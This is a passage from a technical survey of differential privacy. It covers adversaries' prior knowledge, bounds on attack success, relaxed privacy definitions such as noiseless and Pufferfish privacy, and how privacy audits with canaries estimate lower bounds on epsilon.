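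That last number is less reassuring than it sounds. Under their definition, an adversary succeeds by naming the right status, and one who calls everyone healthy is already right 99.99% of the time. Even publishing everyone's medical records could therefore add only 0.01 percentage points. People with the disease would want to know how often the release could expose them. On a Gaussian trade-off curve with the same 52-point maximum, a test that wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 10,000 could detect about 1% of people who are ill.

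Kulynych and colleagues warn of "baseline gaming", in which an organisation reports the risk from an adversary who knows unrealistically little. For a release of medical data, they contrast a marketer who guesses a patient's HIV status from how common the virus is with a journalist who has looked up that patient's age and other details in public sources. The journalist's baseline may be much higher for some patients. For high-risk releases, such as public models, Kulynych and colleagues recommend reporting the largest gain over all baselines.

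### Many targets at once

These bounds concern one unknown record, but attackers often go after many people together. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, describe a game that covers both cases:

1. The game draws n target records, each from its own prior.
2. The mechanism runs on these records and releases an output. It may also use other records, which the adversary knows or has even chosen.
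3. The adversary, who knows the priors and how the mechanism works, makes a list of guesses.
4. A scoring rule gives each target a 1 if the attack succeeded against that person and a 0 if it did not, then adds up the scores.

The scoring rule can require an exact match or accept a close guess, such as an age within two years of the truth. The priors can differ from person to person, but the records must be independent of one another.

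Let pᵢ be the probability that the adversary's actual guess about person i would have been right without the output. Theorem 3.2 applies to pure differential privacy under replacement. For any output, the probability that he succeeds against at least v people is no higher than the probability of getting at least v heads from n independent coins, where coin i lands heads with probability

βᵢ = e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/pᵢ).

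This is the limit from Bayes' rule again, with the numerator and denominator divided by pᵢ. The proof fixes the output, which also fixes the guesses, and then goes through the targets one at a time. Even if the adversary learned the true records of all the earlier targets, Bayes' rule would limit his success on the next one to βᵢ. Adding up the targets this way extends a method other researchers devised for auditing a mechanism with a single training run.

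Suppose 100 people each choose one of ten equally popular answers, and a release about them has ε = 1. Each βᵢ is 23.2%, compared with a prior of 10%. The adversary can expect to get at most about 23 answers right, and has less than a 5% chance of getting 31 or more. A ten-answer version of randomised response reaches this limit exactly. Swanberg and colleagues proved that it reaches the limit whenever no answer is more than e^ε times as common as another.

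The theorem fails without independence. Suppose the ten relatives are either all infected or all healthy. At ε = 1, the theorem would limit the chance of guessing all ten correctly to less than 5%, but an adversary who knows that they all have the same status guesses all ten correctly half the time without seeing any output.

The theorem uses the prior of the guess the adversary actually makes, while the bound by Balle and colleagues uses the prior of the best blind guess. This matters when some secrets are much more common than others. If 18% of people use the same password, the older bound at ε = 1 allows a success rate of about 50%, so an attacker who recovered a rare random password would not exceed it. Under Theorem 3.2, the attacker's posterior for a password with a one-in-a-billion prior can't exceed about 2.7 in a billion.

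For (ε, δ)-differential privacy, Swanberg and colleagues add at most nδ to the probability, where n is the number of targets. For 100 targets at δ = 10⁻⁵, that is at most 0.1 percentage points. The coins then depend on which outputs the mechanism tends to produce, so estimating them takes many runs. A simpler version avoids this estimation by giving every guess the prior of the best blind guess, but the resulting bound is loose when the priors are uneven.

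### Random numbers, names and passwords

Swanberg and colleagues applied these bounds to secrets that a language model might memorise. Tests of memorisation usually plant random strings in the training data, but people's real secrets are easier to guess. They compared three kinds of secret and estimated a prior for each:

- For a random nine-digit number, every possibility has a prior of one in a billion.
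- For a nine-digit password, they assumed that popularity falls with rank according to Zipf's law, under which a few choices are extremely common. "123456789" alone has turned up about 43 million times in leaked data.
- For a person's name in an email, they took 500 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron and collected the names in them. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, then scored how well each name fitted the surrounding text, and they rescaled the scores into probabilities.

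They then calculated limits on advantage for the most likely secret of each kind, and the largest ε that keeps the advantage at or below 0.05, an arbitrary threshold. The table's priors for the name and the password follow from those values of ε, and its remaining small entries follow from the formula for advantage.

| Likeliest secret | Prior | Advantage limit at ε = 1 | Advantage limit at ε = 10 | ε needed for 0.05 |
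|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 1 in a billion | Practically 0 | 0.00002 | 17.8 |
| Name in an email | About 0.5% | 0.01 | About 1 | 2.37 |
| Password | About 18.5% | 0.24 | About 1 | 0.25 |

An ε of 10 would therefore protect random numbers very well but guarantee almost nothing to people with the most common passwords. Risk also varies within one kind of secret. At ε = 1, the limit for a password of median popularity is far below 0.05. A developer who tests a model only with random strings could easily miss the danger to people with common secrets, although a common password is also easy to guess without the model.

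These values of ε come from the formula. To see how close an attack could get, Swanberg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD on 100 canaries, each an identifying tag followed by a secret. They drew each secret from ten newly created tokens according to a scaled-down version of one of the three priors. The adversary saw only the finished model. For each tag, the adversary combined the model's probabilities for the ten possible secrets with the prior and picked the most likely secret.

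For comparison, they also simulated an adversary who drew the best possible inferences from a coded list of the secrets with Gaussian noise added directly to it. This simulation leaves out the language model and represents an adversary who sees every step of DP-SGD, in the ideal case where the possible secrets affect training in completely separate ways.

The simulated adversary nearly reached the bound when all secrets were equally likely, but fell short of it for passwords and names. No attack on that noise could do better, so the bound, which treats every guess as if it were the likeliest secret, is loose there. The attack on GPT-2 did clearly worse than the simulated one, especially at ε = 10 and with uneven priors, though the two were close at ε = 1 and ε = 100. Swanberg and colleagues think the main reason is that the real attacker saw only the final model, which may have forgotten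 secrets it memorised early in training.

They found similar gaps in tables of statistics. They generated 100 artificial people from a model of American survey data, published noisy counts for combinations of three attributes at ε = 1, and tried to recover one attribute for everyone. The attack guessed sex correctly for 65% of people, compared with 56% from the prior alone and a limit of 84% at 95% confidence. At ε = 3, an attack that had to recover more than five attributes per person did no better than the prior. Without noise, the same attack recovered the chosen attribute for everyone, so they suspect that it uses noisy data poorly. Its failure may therefore reflect the weakness of current attacks more than the strength of the protection.

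All these calculations depend on an estimate of what the adversary already knows. An ε of 17.8 protects a random nine-digit number from an adversary who knows none of its digits. If he has seen the first seven digits on a receipt, his prior for the last two is 1/100, and the same ε lets him become practically certain of them. Limiting his advantage to 0.05 would then require an ε of about 1.8.

Swanberg and colleagues worry about how organisations will use their results. A company could point to a low bound for a poorly informed adversary and add less noise, even if the assumptions behind the bound do not hold for its data. They write that such bounds "should not be used as a blanket reason to degrade privacy safeguards", and that in some settings worst-case membership inference may still be the right risk to consider.

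## Guarantees limited to a chosen class of prior beliefs

The bounds on an adversary's gain assume a mechanism that already satisfies differential privacy. Several other privacy definitions require protection only against adversaries whose prior beliefs fall in a chosen class, and some of them let a data holder publish exact figures.

Suppose 1,001 people answer a yes-or-no question and the organiser publishes the exact number who said yes. An adversary wants to know Alice's answer and thinks the other 1,000 people answered by flipping fair coins. If Alice said yes, a total of k needs k − 1 yeses from the others. If she said no, it needs k. The likelihood ratio of yes to no is the number of ways to choose k − 1 people from 1,000 divided by the number of ways to choose k, which simplifies to

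k / (1,001 − k).

At a total of 501 the ratio is 501/500, or 1.002. At 550 it is 550/451, or about 1.22. An adversary who was 50% sure that Alice said yes would become 50.05% sure in the first case and 54.9% sure in the second.

A total of 1,001 would prove that Alice said yes, so no finite ε caps the ratio, even for this adversary. But he thinks such a total has a probability below 10^(−300). Under his beliefs, the exact count satisfies the usual inequality with ε = 0.2 and a δ of about 0.000015, which covers the extreme totals. The other people's answers hide Alice's about as well as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16 would.

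An informed adversary who knows the other 1,000 answers can subtract their total from the exact count to get Alice's answer. Releasing the exact count therefore violates differential privacy for every ε and every δ below 1.

### Noise supplied by other people

*Noiseless privacy* turns this calculation into a definition. Desfontaines, Krahmer and colleagues (2019), in *Differential privacy with partial knowledge*, trace the idea to a 2009 paper and the formal version to 2011. Let θ be a prior over datasets D and over B, the information the adversary already has. A mechanism M satisfies noiseless privacy for a set Θ of such priors if, for every θ in Θ, every value of B, every person i and any two values a and b of her record,

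Pr(M(D) ∈ S | B, Dᵢ = a) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D) ∈ S | B, Dᵢ = b) + δ.

The dataset is random here as well as the mechanism, so the adversary's uncertainty about other people counts as noise.

Real voters are not fair coins. Desfontaines and colleagues consider a referendum with more than 10 million voters, in which the adversary knows 99% of the votes and 100,000 remain unknown. They assume only that the unknown votes are independent and that each is a yes with probability between λ and 1 − λ. One can generate such a vote in two stages: with probability 2λ flip a fair coin, and otherwise draw from a distribution particular to that voter. This is a form of randomised response, and publishing only the total shuffles the responses together, so an existing theorem about shuffled responses applies. For n unknown votes and ε up to 1, the exact total is private if ε is at least as large as both

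√(14 ln(1/δ) / (λ(n − 1))) and 27 / (λ(n − 1)).

With λ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, an ε of 0.18 is enough for the referendum. The formula overestimates the ε needed: for the 1,001 coin-flippers, it gives about 0.56 at the same δ for which the direct calculation gives 0.2. It still improves on earlier results for voters with unequal probabilities, because the δ in those results shrank only in proportion to 1/√n and so stayed far above 1/n.

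### Comparing secrets or comparing datasets

Kifer and Machanavajjhala developed the Pufferfish framework after their no-free-lunch theorem. It extends noiseless privacy from the values of one record to any pair of secrets. The data holder chooses the pairs, such as "Alice has cancer" and "Alice does not have cancer", and a set of priors. Under every prior in the set, the probability of any output given one secret must stay within a factor of e^ε of its probability given the other.

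In *Coupled-Worlds Privacy*, Bassily, Groce and colleagues object that noiseless privacy and Pufferfish forbid learning about populations. In their example, a parameter is equally likely to be +1 or −1, every record is a number very close to it, and the mechanism publishes whichever of the two values is nearer the average. The output is almost certain to be the value that Alice's record is near, so the release counts as a severe breach under both definitions, even though deleting her record would hardly ever change the output. If the adversary already knows the parameter, however, the same mechanism satisfies both definitions. A data holder therefore can't be cautious simply by assuming a well-informed adversary, because a mechanism that meets the definitions for that adversary may fail them for one who knows less.

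Their own definition, *distributional differential privacy*, compares outputs with and without the record, as semantic privacy does. It uses a simulator, an algorithm that runs on every record except Alice's. For every prior in the chosen class, the real output and the simulator's must satisfy the (ε, δ) inequalities in both directions, whatever Alice's record is and whatever the adversary knows. If the class contains every prior, the definition is equivalent to differential privacy.

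In the general framework, *coupled-worlds privacy*, the data holder chooses separately what to protect and what to hide from the simulator. For example, if several schools contribute data, the data holder can protect each pupil's record and hide her whole school's data from the simulator. The pupil then risks little more than if her school had stayed out of the study.

Bassily and colleagues proved that exact sums satisfy distributional differential privacy for a broad class of priors, with a δ that falls exponentially as the dataset grows. But the definition compares a mechanism's output with that of a simulator that lacks one person's record, and the simulator can use correlations to recover that record. In an example from Desfontaines and colleagues, every record appears twice, so the simulator can copy Alice's missing record from its duplicate. A mechanism that publishes the entire dataset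 therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0.

A causal version of the definition, intended to fix this, draws the dataset first and then edits only Alice's record. The simulator can then no longer exploit duplicates. But the definition fails again if every record appears three times and the mechanism changes any record that disagrees with its two copies to match them before publishing everything. Editing Alice's record then has no effect on the output, so ε is again 0.

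Their remedy is to require that the adversary's prior knowledge be independent of the secret. Under this condition, noiseless privacy and the causal version coincide, and knowing more never makes an adversary weaker. The drawback is that the data holder has to decide what the secret is. Suppose married couples tend to vote alike and the adversary wants to learn Alice's vote. The data holder can assume that the adversary does not know her husband's vote either, and protect both votes. If the adversary may know her husband's vote, the definition protects only whether the couple voted alike.

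### Adversaries who plant records

Differential privacy gives the same guarantee whether an adversary learned some of the records or supplied them, because its bound holds for every dataset. Desfontaines and colleagues showed that this difference can matter greatly when a guarantee relies on the adversary's uncertainty about the data.

In their example, 1,000 people vote, each with a one-in-10-million chance of voting yes, and the organiser publishes the number of yeses only if it exceeds 100. An adversary who only knows 100 of the votes will almost certainly see 100 noes and no published total, whatever Alice did. If he controls those 100 votes, he can make them all yes, so a yes from Alice would bring the total to 101 and trigger publication. If she votes no, the total is published only if at least one of the other 899 voters votes yes, which has a probability of about 0.009%.

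The guarantee therefore has two versions. *Active partial-knowledge* privacy requires the noiseless inequality to hold for every possible value of the adversary's background knowledge, because the adversary may have chosen it. *Passive partial-knowledge* privacy averages over those values according to their probability, so δ covers the chance that the background knowledge is unusually revealing as well as the chance that the output is. The two are equivalent when δ = 0, and also for exact counts of independent votes when the known votes belong to a fixed group, since the adversary can subtract those votes whether or not he chose them.

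Suppressing small counts can protect people against a passive adversary. If each of 1,000 people has less than a 0.5% chance of answering yes and the threshold is 18, a theorem gives ε and δ of about 5 in a million against someone who knows nobody's answer. But active attacks are a practical concern. *Research post*, a blog post by Desfontaines under the name Ted, describes how researchers got around a threshold in Facebook's advertising system by controlling the data and the queries.

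### Leakage over a set of priors

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, return to comparing the posterior with the prior. The *pointwise maximal leakage* of an output y is the logarithm of the largest factor by which y raises the probability of any dataset x:

ℓ(y) = ln maxₓ [Pr(D = x | y) / Pr(D = x)].

The same number limits how much easier any feature of the data becomes to guess, including a feature linked to the data by an outside hint. A mechanism satisfies the guarantee for a set of priors if, for every prior in the set, ℓ(y) is at most ε with probability 1 over the released output y.

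Saeidian and colleagues accept Dwork and Naor's theorem that no useful mechanism can prevent every disclosure, but argue that some disclosures are harmless. They do not count it as a breach when the published average height of Lithuanian women reveals Terry Gross's height, because anyone who knew the true distribution of women's heights could already predict that average. They measure predictability by *min-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the best guess is correct. If the leakage under the true distribution is at most ε, no feature with a min-entropy above ε is disclosed to any adversary who considers the same datasets possible.

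This theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a fact counts as "disclosed" only if the adversary becomes certain of it. A fair coin flip has a min-entropy of 0.693, and an ε of 0.69, just below that, still allows the adversary's belief in one outcome to rise from 50% to 99.7%. The theorem also does not cover the informed adversary, who has already ruled out nearly all datasets.

The choice of priors determines how strict the guarantee is. If the set contains every prior under which records are independent, limiting the leakage about each record to ε is equivalent to ε-differential privacy. If the set contains all priors, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between any two datasets must be at most ε. The largest value of this logarithm is called the leakage capacity.

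A narrower class of priors gives a smaller leakage bound for the same mechanism. Take a count with Laplace noise at ε = 1. If each person's chance of a yes lies between 30% and 70%, the leakage about that person is at most 0.58. If the chance is known to be close to 50%, the bound falls to about 0.38. Saeidian and colleagues present the smaller bound as allowing less noise. But an adversary with a prior of 50% can still become 73.1% sure, which is 1.46 times the prior, and 0.38 is the natural logarithm of 1.46. The bound is smaller because the ratio of posterior to prior can't be large when the prior is near 50%, and the adversary learns no less than before.

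They also describe how a data holder might answer, without adding noise, whether a database contains more than a certain number of women. Suppose the database holds 1,000 people, each independently a woman with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the threshold is 200. By their formula, a truthful "yes" has a leakage below 10⁻¹¹. A truthful "no" would have a leakage above 25, but its probability is less than 7 in a trillion. However, someone who knows that exactly 200 of the other 999 people are women learns the last person's gender from either answer.

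### Why attacks fail at large ε

Companies often deploy differential privacy with ε of 7 or more. At ε = 7 the guarantee allows a membership attack that is right 99.9% of the time, yet the best published attacks do badly against models trained with even larger ε. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, Lowy, Li and colleagues attribute this gap to what real attackers don't know.

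The definition of *practical membership privacy* starts from a known pool of 2n records, such as a hospital's patient records. A random half of the pool becomes the dataset. The attacker knows the pool but not which half was used. For every record in the pool, the probabilities of any output with the record in the dataset and with it left out must be within a factor of e^ε of each other, plus a small δ if needed. With δ = 0, no such attacker can correctly guess whether a record is in the dataset more than 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) of the time.

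Every ε-differentially private mechanism meets this condition with the same ε, and often with a much smaller one. Lowy and colleagues tested a mechanism that picks one of ten candidate points, favouring those close to the data. On normally distributed data, an ε of 28.5 for differential privacy corresponded to 2.14 for practical membership privacy. Restricting the comparison to datasets drawn from the actual pool reduced ε from 28.5 to 5, because the pool was far from the worst case. The attacker's uncertainty about the other records reduced it further, to 2.14.

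They call 2.14 a meaningful guarantee, but it lets an attacker be right 89% of the time. In a test with two extreme outliers in the pool, however, ε = 10 became 0.123, which limits the attacker to 53%. Only someone who knows whether the outliers are in the dataset can account for their effect on the output.

These datasets had only six records, because computing time grows exponentially with the number of records. Tests of averages with Gaussian noise could use 100 records. In one of these tests, which included outliers, an ε of 5 became about 1. That test used δ = 0.01, which is 1/n and would also permit publishing one random person's record. The experiments show how uncertainty can protect people at large ε, but they are too small to show how much it does so in a real training set.

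In *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model*, Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2023) instead assume that the adversary has never seen the target's record. He knows the rest of the dataset and must decide whether the model was trained on it alone or with the target's record added. He can calculate what the output should look like without the target's record, but not which way the record would shift it, so he has to look for a shift in either direction.

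Suppose a single number is released with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equals the number's sensitivity. At a 5% false positive rate, an adversary who knows whether the record would raise or lower the number detects it 26% of the time, compared with 17% for one who must test for both. Kaissis and colleagues describe such limits with a trade-off curve and call the property *detection resilience*. They point out that it does not hold once the adversary has auxiliary information. If he obtains the missing record, his detection rate returns to 26%.

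If a mechanism already satisfies differential privacy, a wrong assumption about the attacker does limited harm. The original ε guarantee still holds even if the attacker knows everything, though it may be weak. An exact count has no such guarantee if the assumption is wrong.

### A second release

Suppose the organiser publishes the exact number of yeses among all 1,001 people, which is 501, and later the exact number among everyone except Alice, which is 500. For the adversary who believes the answers are coin flips, the first figure has a likelihood ratio of 1.002, and the second, taken alone, reveals nothing about her. But subtracting the second from the first shows that she said yes. A firm can produce the same pair without anyone asking for the second figure, by publishing exact survey totals before and after Alice leaves, if nobody else joins, leaves or changes their answer.

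Differentially private releases avoid this collapse because each one adds fresh random noise, so their ε values add up. An exact count relies on other people's answers for its noise, and the next count reuses those answers after the adversary has learned something about them from the first.

Bassily and colleagues could prove a composition result only under extra conditions, including that the second mechanism stays private even against an adversary who has seen the first one's output. Desfontaines and colleagues measure how much the first output changes the logarithm of the second output's likelihood ratio. If the change is at most c, the total ε of the two releases is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + c. (Their theorem states 2c, but the proof needs only c.) For the two counts about Alice, c is infinite, but it is zero if the releases use independent parts of the data, such as the number of new users who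 register each month.

Leaks of individual answers reduce privacy more gradually. The table shows what the exact count reveals about Alice as the adversary learns more of the other 1,000 answers. He starts out 50% sure about Alice and treats every unknown answer as a fair coin flip.

| Other answers still unknown | Belief that Alice said yes, at a total one standard deviation above the middle | Chance that the total makes him certain |
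|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | Practically 0 |
| 100 | 55% | Practically 0 |
| 10 | 65% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0 | 100% if she did | Certain |

He can reach the last row without knowing any individual answer, if he learns the one subtotal that leaves Alice out.

### How much accuracy the assumption saves

Bassily and colleagues defend these definitions with the example of Facebook publishing its users' exact average income. To learn one user's income from it, an adversary would need unrealistically precise knowledge of millions of others, so they think differential privacy is stricter than necessary there. Elections are an even better example, because officials publish exact totals, few people regard this as a breach of privacy, and voters would not accept noisy results. Noiseless privacy, unlike differential privacy, explains why this is acceptable.

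The argument from accuracy is weaker for ordinary statistics. An exact count hides Alice only if many other answers are uncertain to the adversary, and in a large population the noise that differential privacy requires is relatively small. For the 1,001 answers, Laplace noise at ε = 0.2 has a standard deviation of about 7, less than half the natural variation of 16 that hides her in the exact count. In the referendum, noise at ε = 0.18 would change a total of millions by about 8 votes. Relying on the adversary's ignorance preserves more accuracy when a data holder publishes many detailed figures, or when noise would badly damage a trained model. However, multiple releases about the same people are also the hardest case for composition.

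*Lowering the cost of anonymization* reports that these definitions are rarely used in practice, probably because they guarantee nothing if the assumptions about the adversary are wrong. Desfontaines began his doctoral research in 2016 thinking that differential privacy assumed too strong an adversary. Writing as Ted, he later concluded that weakening the assumption "is dangerous, costs a lot, and doesn't buy much". Lowy and colleagues likewise advise against using practical membership privacy as a substitute for differential privacy, and offer it as a way to interpret ε.

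A data holder can also add noise to a result that the adversary's uncertainty already protects. Desfontaines and colleagues consider an exact count of 100,000 independent answers with λ = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. By their formula, its ε is about 0.25 for an adversary who knows none of the answers and rises as he learns more. Adding Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 keeps ε at or below 0.5 whatever he knows. Once he knows about 74,000 of the answers, the noise protects more than his remaining uncertainty does.

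## How a privacy audit works and what it fixes in advance

The proof behind a reported ε applies only if the software does what the proof assumes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who checked implementations of one well-known mechanism by hand and found that most were not differentially private at all. A privacy audit tests the running software by attacking it repeatedly. The auditor then calculates the smallest ε that would let the attack succeed as often as it did. This is a lower bound on ε, whereas the proof gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the ε the developer claims, the proof or the software is probably wrong.

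### The standard audit

Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, set out the usual procedure. With a coin to choose between the datasets, it runs as follows:

1. The auditor picks a dataset and a canary, which is a record whose presence should be easy to detect.
2. She flips a fair coin to decide whether to add the canary, then runs the mechanism.
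3. She computes a score from the output that tends to be higher when the canary was there. For a trained model, the score might be how well the model predicts the canary's label.
4. If the score passes a threshold, the attack guesses "there". Otherwise it guesses "absent".
5. She repeats steps 2 to 4 with fresh randomness, often hundreds or thousands of times.
6. From the wrong guesses, she calculates an upper confidence limit for the false positive rate α and another for the false negative rate β.
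7. She converts the two limits into a lower bound on ε.

Many auditors skip the coin and run the mechanism equally often with and without the canary.

The last step turns the definition around. Differential privacy requires 1 − β ≤ e^ε × α + δ, and the same with α and β swapped. Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln[(1 − β − δ)/α] and ε ≥ ln[(1 − α − δ)/β],

and the auditor reports whichever bound is larger. She can't put the observed error rates into these formulas, because an attack may have been lucky. The usual remedy is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still occur 2.5% of the time. Each limit fails in at most 2.5% of audits, so both hold in at least 95%.

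Suppose an auditor trains 500 models with the canary and 500 without it, and δ is negligible. The attack raises 25 false alarms and misses the canary 150 times, so the observed false-alarm and miss rates are 5% and 30%. The upper confidence limits on these rates are about 7.3% and 34.2%. The first formula gives ln(0.658/0.073), or about 2.2, and the second gives about 1.0, so she can report with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2.2. The observed rates alone would give ln(0.70/0.05), or 2.6. Her result refutes a claim of ε = 2 but is compatible with ε = 4.

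### The ceiling set by the number of runs

Now suppose the attack makes no mistakes at all in 500 runs on each side. The true error rates could still be slightly above zero. An attack with error rate p makes no mistakes in n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the upper limit is the p at which this equals 0.025:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n) ≈ 3.69/n.

For n = 500 this is 0.735%, and the lower bound on ε is ln(0.99265/0.00735), or about 4.9. No attack can give a higher bound with this number of runs and this conversion. Even a mechanism that publishes every record in full, and so violates differential privacy for every ε, would get a lower bound of about 4.9.

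| Runs on each side | Highest lower bound on ε at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 |

Certifying each additional unit of ε takes about 2.7 times as many runs. An auditor with a perfect attack would need about 11,000 runs on each side to certify ε = 8.

Auditors can get past this ceiling by assuming that the mechanism's trade-off curve has the Gaussian shape. They then estimate its parameter from

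μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

again using the upper limits for α and β, and convert μ into ε at the chosen δ. (Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ.) With this method, Dorseuil and colleagues certified an ε of about 8.1 from 500 models on each side, for a training procedure with a proven ε of 10.

The Gaussian conversion gives a stronger bound because it assumes a Gaussian shape. In the example with 25 false alarms and 150 misses, it gives μ of at least 1.86, and therefore ε of at least 9.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. But a form of randomised response with ε = 2.64 can produce error rates of exactly 5% and 30%. For such a mechanism, a lower bound of 9.1 would be badly wrong. The Gaussian shape is a good approximation for DP-SGD that works as intended, but an auditor looking for bugs can't assume it.

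### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

The confidence limits are also valid only if the auditor chose the threshold before seeing the scores. Many auditors instead try every threshold and report the highest bound. This favours thresholds at which chance raised the bound, so the reported bound is too high more than 5% of the time.

Dorseuil and colleagues measured this on simulated Gaussian mechanisms whose true μ they knew, running 10,000 audits for each combination of μ and sample size. When they reported the best threshold without correction, the bound exceeded the true value more often as the sample size grew. At μ = 2, the share of false bounds rose from 1.8% with 100 samples on each side to 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000, the highest rate for any combination. A regulator who relied on such audits could wrongly accuse a correct implementation about one time in five.

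The auditor has several valid alternatives. She can choose the threshold on part of the data and calculate the bound from the rest, or divide the permitted 5% error among a list of thresholds fixed beforehand. With 100 thresholds on the list, the ceiling for 500 runs on each side falls from 4.9 to about 4.1. She can also use an inequality that covers every threshold at once, but it adds the same margin to every error rate, 6 percentage points for 500 runs. As a default, Dorseuil and colleagues suggest splitting the scores into five parts, using each part in turn to choose a threshold and the other four to calculate a bound, and reporting the highest of the five bounds after correcting for picking the highest.

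They then repeated published audits that had left out the correction. The best valid method gave bounds between 5% and 93% lower. The largest drop was from 0.54 to 0.04, for a model with a proven ε of 1. Selection bias accounts for only part of this drop, because the valid methods are also stricter than they need to be. In the simulations, they gave a false bound in fewer than 0.5% of audits, although 5% was allowed.

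### What the auditor fixes

The table compares the auditor's choices with what the definition of differential privacy covers.

| Choice | Usual practice | What the definition covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of datasets | One dataset, with and without the canary | Every pair of neighbouring datasets |
| Canary | A mislabelled image, or an artificial gradient planted during training | Every possible record |
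| Probability of inclusion | One half | The definition contains no such probability |
| Attack | A threshold on one score | Every way of using the output |
| Access | The finished model, or all the intermediate models too | Everything the mechanism releases |
| Number of runs | One to several thousand | Exact probabilities |

The auditor also fixes δ and the definition of "neighbouring" datasets, which can differ either by replacing a record or by adding or removing one. Annamalai and colleagues found several important papers that do not specify which definition they audited. They propose that every audit come with a card listing the guarantee, the definition of neighbouring, the adversary's access and the method for the confidence interval.

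Some of these choices conflict. The proof for DP-SGD assumes that the adversary sees the model after every training step, though developers usually release only the final model. An auditor who sees every step and plants gradients directly can get close to the proven ε, but she has to modify the training software and may miss bugs in the parts she bypasses. If she only supplies records and looks at the finished model, she tests the software as people use it, but her bound is usually much lower. Annamalai and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on auditing and concluded that auditors have gotten a bound close to the true ε from few runs of unmodified software only for simple mechanisms, such as adding Gaussian noise to a number.

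### Three meanings of "prior"

Writers on auditing use the word "prior" for three different things, and a change in one need not affect the others.

The coin's bias is the probability that the canary is in the dataset. If that probability were 90%, an attacker who always said "there" would be right 90% of the time without looking at the output. The standard audit measures errors separately for runs with and without the canary, so the bias only determines how many runs there are of each kind. This attacker never misses the canary, but he raises a false alarm in every run without it, so the lower bound on ε is zero despite his 90% accuracy.

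The adversary's prior, as in earlier sections, consists of his beliefs about records, such as how common a password is or how one relative's illness is related to another's. In the standard audit, the attacker is an informed adversary who knows the canary and every other record. He is unsure only of how the coin landed. If the audit asks him to guess what a record contains, his beliefs about its possible values also matter.

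The third prior is the auditor's own probability distribution over the attack's error rates. Some auditors update such a prior with the observed errors and use the resulting Bayesian limits in place of the confidence limits, which can give higher lower bounds on ε. Suppose the attack made no mistakes in 500 runs on each side. An auditor who began by considering all error rates equally likely would get an upper limit of 0.73% and a lower bound on ε of about 4.9, as before. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, the limit would be 0.50% and the bound about 5.3. The mechanism and the attack are the same in both cases, and neither prior is about anyone's records.

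### Many canaries in one run

Training a large language model a thousand times for an audit is impractical. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to use many canaries in a single run instead. The auditor prepares m canaries, flips a separate fair coin for each to decide whether to include it, and trains the model once. She then scores every canary and uses the scores to guess "in" for those with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, making no guess about the rest.

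The guesses all depend on the same model, so the auditor can't treat them as independent trials. Steinke and colleagues solved this with an argument that Swanberg and colleagues later extended to other kinds of attack. In their audit, Steinke and colleagues give every canary a prior of 1/2. Under pure differential privacy, the chance of getting at least v of r guesses right is then no higher than the chance of getting at least v heads from r independent coins that land heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If δ is above zero, they add a term of at most 2mδ to this bound.

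Suppose an attacker makes 100 guesses and gets 80 right, with δ = 0. Accuracy of 80% corresponds to ε = ln 4, or about 1.4. The lower bound at 95% confidence is about 0.96, because at any smaller ε the chance of 80 or more correct guesses would be below 5%. The number of guesses also limits how high this bound can go. Even if every guess is right, it is only 3.5 with 100 guesses and 5.8 with 1,000.

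Steinke and colleagues planted 5,000 canaries while training an image classifier, and certified an ε of at least 1.8 for a model with a proven ε of 4. They tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which creates the same selection problem as with thresholds. They acknowledged this but called it a minor issue. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the experiment with a valid method, the bounds were 13% to 34% lower.

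### What a single run cannot find

With enough runs and the right pair of datasets, the standard audit can get as close to the true ε as the auditor likes. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) proved in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that the one-run method can't always do this, even with unlimited canaries and the best possible attack. They give three mechanisms that violate pure differential privacy for every ε but look almost harmless in a one-run audit.

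- One mechanism publishes a single random record. The auditor learns how one coin landed and nothing about the rest. If she makes only that guess, one correct answer proves nothing. If she makes 100 guesses, she can expect to get only about 50 or 51 right.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise publishes nothing. In 99 audits out of 100, the auditor sees nothing.
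- The third takes a list of bits and publishes only whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Someone who knows all the bits but one can work out the last, but the auditor doesn't know how any of the coins landed, so the output tells her nothing about any single bit.

Keinan and colleagues call the problem in the last example interference. It arises because the auditor, unlike an informed adversary, doesn't know which of the other canaries were included. To her, each one is a coin flip, as the other people's answers were to the adversary in the exact-count example. Suppose a mechanism publishes exactly how many of 1,001 canaries it received. If the total is above half, her best guess is "in" for every canary, and otherwise "out". She will guess correctly about 51% of the time, which is usually too close to one half to certify any ε above zero.

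They also found the exact limit on accuracy. For canary i and output o, let

ℓᵢ(o) = ln[Pr(o | coin i landed heads) / Pr(o | coin i landed tails)],

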